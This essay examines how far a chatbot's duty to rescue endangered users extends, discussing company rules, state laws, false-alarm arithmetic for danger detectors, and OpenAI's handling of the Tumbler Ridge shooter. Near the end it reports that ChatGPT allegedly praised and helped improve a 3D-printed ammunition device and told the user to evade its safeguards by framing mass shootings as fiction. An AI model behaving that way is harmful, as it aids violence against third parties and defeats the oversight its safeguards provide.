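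The usual objection to a morality with unlimited demands is that it would take over people's lives. That objection is much weaker for a chatbot, so if accepting such demands is ever reasonable, it should be reasonable for a chatbot.

A different objection does apply to chatbots. Sterri and Moen adapt a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which you are on your way to sell an uninsured Rolex and use the money to save three children from malaria. You pass a drowning child and have no time to take off the watch, which the water will ruin. Singer and Unger seem committed to saying that you should walk on, since three lives are more than one, but most people find that conclusion appalling.

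A company could face the same choice every day. In Sterri and Moen's example, saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation costs $3,000. At a hypothetical $6 per human review, the same money would pay for 500 reviews. If the reviewers prevent fewer than one death in every 500 cases and do no other good of similar value, the company should apparently dismiss them and give the money to the foundation. A helper that accepts every demand may therefore abandon the person asking it for help.

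Sterri and Moen reply on behalf of consequentialists that people rarely know all the effects of their actions, and that they tend to make exceptions in their own favor when they are free to. People who want the best results should therefore nearly always follow ordinary rescue norms and blame those who break them. A chatbot has a further reason to follow these norms. If users learned that it might sacrifice their interests to help malaria patients, many would stop telling it when they were in danger.

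Sterri and Moen still allow exceptions in extreme cases, and say it would arguably be right to let one child drown if that saved a thousand people far away. Someone who meets two emergencies in a lifetime will almost certainly never face such a choice, but a system that handles 93.6 million a year might often conclude that it had. If it wrongly made an exception once in every 100,000 emergencies, it would abandon 936 people a year. This is a good reason to give the system a firm rule against such exceptions, even if Singer and Unger are right about what matters.

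### What current rules require

The published rules for chatbots are closest to the idea of a defined post. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. Dataconomy's *Anthropic overhauls Claude's constitution with new safety ethics principles* (2026) quotes the rule that when there is a risk to human life, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give them basic safety information, "even if it cannot go into more detail than this".

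Any danger to life triggers this rule, so it covers chest pain and a faulty gas heater as well as suicide. Its wording about detail matters when a business has restricted Claude to one subject. A recipe assistant needn't discuss cardiology, but it should tell a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. The rule doesn't cap the number of users Claude must help, but it limits the burden by requiring very little for each one.

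The constitution also distinguishes between not causing harm and intervening unasked to prevent it, and treats Claude's role as a reason to restrict such intervention. This is much like the difference between answering emergency calls and patrolling the district. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

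Under the September 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, models were to respond supportively to users with thoughts of suicide or self-harm and point them towards help such as crisis lines. They were also to pursue only goals that followed from their instructions, and not to act as self-appointed enforcers of law or morality. A model following the spec could urge a user to get help but had no general mission to prevent harm.

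Legislators in California and New York have chosen a narrower trigger, a user expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, roughly those that respond in a humanlike way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services.

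| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | A risk to human life | Referral to emergency services or basic safety information | Serious harms that don't threaten life |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (September 2025) | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A supportive reply that points to help | A general mission to prevent harm |
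| California's SB 243, as enacted | A companion chatbot's user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | A prevention protocol, referral to a crisis service and, later, annual reports | Medical emergencies, accidents and people who aren't users |
| New York's law, as enacted | An AI companion's user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect this, and referral to a crisis service | Medical emergencies, accidents and people who aren't users |

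Under these rules, a system's duties depend on what happens in a conversation, much as a dispatcher's duties depend on a call. The system can't stop after helping a certain number of people, as it could under a cap, but it doesn't have to do all the good it can, as Singer and Unger might require. Like Sterri and Moen's insurance scheme, the rules cover grave dangers and require only limited help.

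The two state laws cover suicide but not heart attacks, which are at least as clear a case for rescue, perhaps because a chatbot can contribute to a suicide but seldom causes a heart attack. California's requirement to stop chatbots from producing harmful content is closer to a rule against creating hazards than to a duty to rescue strangers. If these laws are meant to keep chatbots from causing harm, their narrow scope makes sense, but they don't cover everything a chatbot owes people in danger.

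Referral is also only a small part of what people with rescue jobs do. A dispatcher who only gave callers another phone number would soon lose her job. The chatbot Sophie Rottenberg confided in had recommended a crisis line, so in that respect it had already done what the California and New York laws now require. A more demanding rule might require a trained person to read such conversations within an hour, or someone to stay in contact until other help arrived. Either would be closer to a real rescue service, and the company would need enough staff to provide it for everyone who wrote.

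## Who bears the costs when an AI system intervenes

Human review, helpline calls and police visits all burden somebody, but they don't appear to burden the chatbot. Some people will therefore think the expansion argument is harmless. Limits on helping protect people's evenings, savings and friendships, and a chatbot has none of these. It can respond to three emergencies a second, and if every unmet need counted as a case for rescue, it could respond to those too.

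This objection depends on its assumption about what limits protect. Murphy, Woollard and Hooker each defend a limit for a different reason, and not all of those reasons depend on the helper having a life of its own. Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system could have interests. If it does, a limit might protect it too.

### Does a helper with nothing to lose need a limit?

A system that loses no well-being by helping never reaches Murphy's limit, but companies can still raise his complaint about having to make up for others who do nothing. Suppose five equally popular chatbots send so many people to a crisis line that it needs another £50 million a year. Each company's fair share is £10 million. If four pay nothing, the owners and staff of the fifth can object to paying the full £50 million, much as Jane can object to doing John's share. The crisis line's volunteers can object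 too, because they have to take the calls whether or not anyone pays. Fairness may therefore limit what the people behind the system owe, but it is no reason for the chatbot to leave a message unanswered.

Woollard's reason is that a person's body and belongings must be mostly hers to use. A chatbot has no body and its servers belong to a company, but its users have bodies, homes and private conversations. A company that reads a user's messages to find out whether a stranger is in danger uses her private conversations for the stranger's benefit. A police officer who turns up at the wrong house uses the resident's home in the same way, but far more forcefully.

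Woollard's argument is about what rescuers must give up, but it seems fair to extend it to users. A user would have very little that was really her own if her messages and front door could be used whenever a stranger needed them. If anything, the user's claim is stronger than a rescuer's, because the company imposes the sacrifice on her, perhaps without telling her, whereas a rescuer is morally required to make it herself.

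Hooker's limit depends on how hard it is to teach people to make large sacrifices, and an AI system differs most from a human being in this respect. His definition of the best code, as quoted by Woollard, excludes any generations that live after a breakthrough has made demanding codes much easier to teach. If a pill made children glad to give away everything they owned, the best code for those children might be extremely demanding. Without the exclusion, that code could determine what people owe today, even though nobody today has taken the pill.

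Training an AI system is a lot like giving it the pill. Parents have to start again with every child, but a company can train one model and run millions of copies of it, and it doesn't have to overcome the model's fondness for holidays. In Hooker's example of the two codes, the undemanding Code A was worth *n* and cost 1 to teach, while the demanding Code B was worth *n* + 5 and cost 7. Suppose training a system to follow either of them costs only 0.5:

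**Code A = n − 0.5**

**Code B = n + 5 − 0.5 = n + 4.5**

Code B, which lost by 1 when the pupils were children, now wins by 5.

Hooker could reply that his clause sets aside agents who are this easy to teach, so an AI system should follow the code that suits people. But it would be odd if the point at which a chatbot could stop helping depended on how hard it is to bring up a child. The clause makes more sense as protection for people against a standard that doesn't suit them, and that reading allows a stricter standard for systems that can meet it.

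He could also say that his code is for people and that AI systems are just things people make. The best code would then need a rule about how engineers should train them. Teaching engineers to build generous AI systems shouldn't be hard, since the engineers wouldn't make the sacrifices themselves. On either reading, the difficulty of teaching does little to limit what an AI helper should do.

Hooker's method still counts every other effect of a rule. A demanding rule for people mostly burdens whoever follows it. If a company trains a chatbot to look hard for danger, the burden falls on users, such as a novelist who is referred to a crisis line over a murder scene, or a tired parent who asks about sleep and gets a talk on depression. Training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to predict, and the chatbot then repeats the same mistake in millions of conversations. A rule-consequentialist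 would therefore still limit the system, but to protect the people it affects.

### Who pays instead

The burden falls first on the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, that scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the conversations that the tools flag, and a smaller number go on to a deeper investigation. The work also burdens the staff. The Pulitzer Center describes a worker called Sarah who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

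The burden also falls on the people who wrote the diaries, most of whom are in no danger. Neville gives the example of Crisis Text Line, a service for people in crisis. It shared anonymised conversations with its commercial spin-off, Loris.ai, which was developing customer-service software. When reporters revealed this in 2022, the public reacted so badly that the charity soon ended the arrangement. Neville also describes a "transparency dilemma", in which people trust a service less when it discloses that it uses AI, but lose more trust if it hides this and they find out later. A company that scans conversations for emergencies faces much the same dilemma.

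Scanning can also defeat its own purpose. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about a user whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, warns that people who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would hide some of those who most need help. Suppose a hundred users are in danger and a detector identifies 95% of those who confide in the AI. If fear of a police visit stops twenty of them from confiding, the detector identifies 76 instead of 95.

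Emergency services have to sort through the alerts. Companies already send a very large number of reports about child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports from the company between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. Those reports concern a different problem, and the centre exists to receive them. A local police force that received 700 chatbot alerts a day would have to read them all to find the urgent ones, which would take officers away from other calls.

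An intervention can override a choice that the user was entitled to make. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has thought about suicide and that her husband must not find out, because he hits her. If the system alerts him as her next of kin, it may put her in more danger. Even when an alert wouldn't endanger the user, an adult may have good reasons for wanting to decide who learns about her illness.

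The burden on each person depends on whether the system informs the user, refers her to a service, alerts a third party or acts directly.

| What the system does | Example | Who decides what happens next | Who suffers most from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | It explains that a faulty gas heater can make people drowsy | The user | The user, who wastes a few minutes |
| Refer | It gives the number of a crisis line | The user | The user, who may feel brushed off |
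| Alert | It tells a relative or the police | Whoever receives the alert | The user and anyone who lives with her |
| Act directly | It closes an account or blocks a payment | The system or the company | The user, who may get no chance to object |

It is easy to accept an unlimited duty to inform users and refer them to help, because both leave the user in control. Alerting others or acting directly takes control away from her, so the system needs much better evidence that she, or someone she threatens, is in danger. That evidence is hard to get when emergencies are rare.

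### One correct alert in 106

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in imminent danger in a given week. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. This sounds very accurate. For a million users, the results are:

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

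Of the 10,094 people the detector flags, 95 are in danger, or about one in 106. The detector is rarely wrong about any particular person, but safe people outnumber people in danger by 9,999 to one, so the 1% of safe people it wrongly flags still far outnumber the people in danger.

Whether one in 106 is good enough depends on the response. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is correct, *b* the benefit of the response to someone in danger, and *h* the harm it does to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm on average when:

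**p × b > (1 − p) × h**

When *p* is one in 106, the benefit to the person who needs help has to be more than 105 times the harm to each person who doesn't. A helpline number easily meets this condition. If it takes five seconds to read, the 105 people who didn't need it lose about nine minutes in total, and the person who did need it may get help that night.

If the system sent police instead of offering a phone number, officers would visit 105 people who were in no danger for each one who was. Most of those not in danger would be puzzled or embarrassed, but some would be terrified, a few would have to explain the visit to a violent partner, and occasionally someone might get hurt. A visit may do more good than a phone number because it can save someone who would never have called. But for the visits to do more good than harm, the benefit to the person in danger would have to be more than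 105 times the average harm to each person who wasn't, which is hard to believe.

A second check changes the answer. Suppose trained reviewers read all 10,094 flagged conversations, recognise 90% of the real emergencies and pass on only 1% of the false alarms. The police then receive reports about roughly 86 people in danger and 100 who are safe, so 46% of the reports are correct. For the visits to do more good than harm overall, the benefit of visiting someone in danger now has to be only about 1.2 times the harm of visiting someone who is safe, which is far easier to believe.

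The reviewers also miss nine or ten people whom the detector had caught, so about 14 of the original hundred get no visit. Checking also takes a lot of work. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the detector would flag about 12 million people a week. At ten minutes each, that would keep about 50,000 reviewers busy full-time. A company could hire fewer reviewers by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more people.

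The figure of one in 106 also depends on what counts as danger. If the detector looked for the explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI estimates 0.15% of weekly users show, about one flag in eight would be correct. But many people in that group aren't in danger this week, so a police visit would often be a mistake even when the flag was correct.

If false alarms fell on users at random each week, 41% of users would get at least one in a year. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and people with a dark sense of humour.

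Some people will object to adding up harms in this way. When one person faces a thousand requests for £20, we count the payments together because the same person makes all of them. But the 105 people with police at the door are different people, who each have one unpleasant evening. None of them has a complaint as serious as a death, so perhaps the police should visit all 106.

This is a good argument for tolerating small intrusions. But each of the 105 has a complaint that doesn't depend on how many others there are. She can object that the company sent officers to her home when the odds were 105 to one that she was fine and the chatbot could have asked her what she meant. Asking takes almost no effort, and a reviewer might learn more from her answer than from anything else in the conversation.

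### Errors in real systems

The detector in this example is invented, and the figures for real systems are less complete. Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* summarises what OpenAI published in October 2025. The company trains its models to direct people to help such as crisis lines, but admitted that they fail to do so 9% of the time. That figure covers missed referrals but not unnecessary ones. Missed referrals matter more when the response is as mild as a phone number, because giving the number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm.

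False alarms and missed alerts both matter. If parents have linked their accounts with their teenager's, OpenAI may notify them when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It doesn't show parents the conversations and tells them only what they need to keep the teenager safe, which reduces the harm of a false alarm. But in October 2026, Chakarian reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that these protections had failed. A missed alert can be worse than having no alerts at all, because parents who rely on the system may assume their child is fine when they receive no alert.

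A test can also make a detector look far better than it will be in use. Suppose researchers test the invented detector on 100 emergencies and 100 ordinary conversations. It flags 95 of the emergencies and one of the ordinary conversations, so 99% of its flags are correct. Among the million users, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A useful study therefore has to report both error rates and how common emergencies were in its sample.

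It also needs a reliable way to tell which cases were emergencies. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed. They were judging the replies rather than the danger, but danger is probably not much easier to judge from text alone.

Even less is public about reports to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave this total without saying how many reports led to arrests or how it compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said the reports were helping to disrupt violent plots. That may well be true, but the total doesn't show how many of the people OpenAI reported had planned nothing, or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

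### The Tumbler Ridge account

According to AppSo, OpenAI reports threats against other people to the authorities but doesn't report self-harm. One reason to treat them differently is that a police visit may make someone who threatens self-harm stop confiding in anyone, and that is the person the visit was meant to help. When the threat is against a neighbour, the person making it can't waive the neighbour's claim to protection. But the company still has to decide how serious a threat must be before it calls the police, and its best-known decision not to call them preceded one of Canada's worst mass shootings.

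In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister the following February, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

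*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, quotes the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." Some employees who reviewed the account wanted to contact the police. OpenAI later told the *Globe and Mail* that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The same worry about false alarms makes a police visit hard to justify at one in 106.

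On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 other people were injured. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the attack.

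Closing the account hadn't kept her off ChatGPT either, because she had opened a second one. O'Leary admitted that the company found it only after her name became public, despite having a system to catch banned users who return.

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, also set out what OpenAI had changed. Several months earlier, the company had begun working with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria. Under the new criteria, it could report a user even if they hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would report the account it closed in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flags were.

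Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. According to DW, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

The new criteria make it less clear what counts as an emergency. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Perhaps Van Rootselaar was close to violence in June and then drew back, in which case the danger was imminent and the reviewers missed it. If she was not close to violence then, a company that would report her today is calling a danger months away "imminent". It has good reasons to do so, since the police need time to act and the company may not get another warning. But a looser test also catches more people who write about violence and never commit any.

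British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and its case depends on how little the company would have had to do to intervene. The province claims that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It also alleges that the review team recommended a report and that the company's leadership refused, though no court has tested this.

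We can't know whether a call would have worked. Officers might have found weapons or got her into treatment, or they might have left with no grounds to act. But the province is right that the company can't use the effort of making a call as an excuse. Its only respectable reason for staying silent was that such calls also harm users who write similar things but pose no danger. To judge whether that reason was good enough, we would need to know how many such users there were, which we can't learn from a single catastrophe.

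The lawsuits also raise a charge that has little to do with rescue. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If this is accurate, OpenAI was more than a bystander that failed to call for help.

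By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Premier Eby blamed the newest claims on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the claims. In November, it argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects conversations with AI as it protects books and video games, McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

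OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the exchanges about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, although the province opposed secrecy. The logs may show how much information the reviewers had in June 2025.

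### Reports that investigators can check

Doctors have faced a similar conflict for decades. Rulli and Millum point out that psychiatrists have a legal and moral duty to warn anyone a dangerous patient threatens, and this duty can override the patient's right to confidentiality. But a psychiatrist has usually met the patient, can ask him questions and sees far fewer people than a chatbot does. Patients who make threats in a consulting room are also probably more dangerous, on average, than users who type something violent. A company that takes on the same duty with less evidence will therefore be wrong more often.

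OpenAI made just over 200 reports in three months, or about two a day from more than a billion users, whereas the hypothetical detector would flag 12 million people a week. This suggests that the company reports only the most alarming cases. Two of them show how much depends on what the police can find out for themselves.

The first began in March 2026, when a 25-year-old man in Florida started telling ChatGPT about a break-up. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing *USA Today*, reports that he later threatened to rape and murder his former girlfriend and said he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers went to check on the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her, so they didn't have to rely on what he had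 told ChatGPT. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

In the other case, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If the lawyer is right, the man lost nearly two months of freedom and all contact with his son because of a false alarm. Otherwise, the report may have saved the boy's life.

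In Florida, the investigators received only the man's side of the conversation, and the farmer's lawyer says the same happened in Brazil. This makes a report harder to judge, because a violent sentence that a user volunteers means something different from one he writes after a chatbot asks him to continue a story. Sending the chatbot's replies too would expose more of a private conversation, but if the company had reported the user by mistake, they would be the best evidence in his defence.
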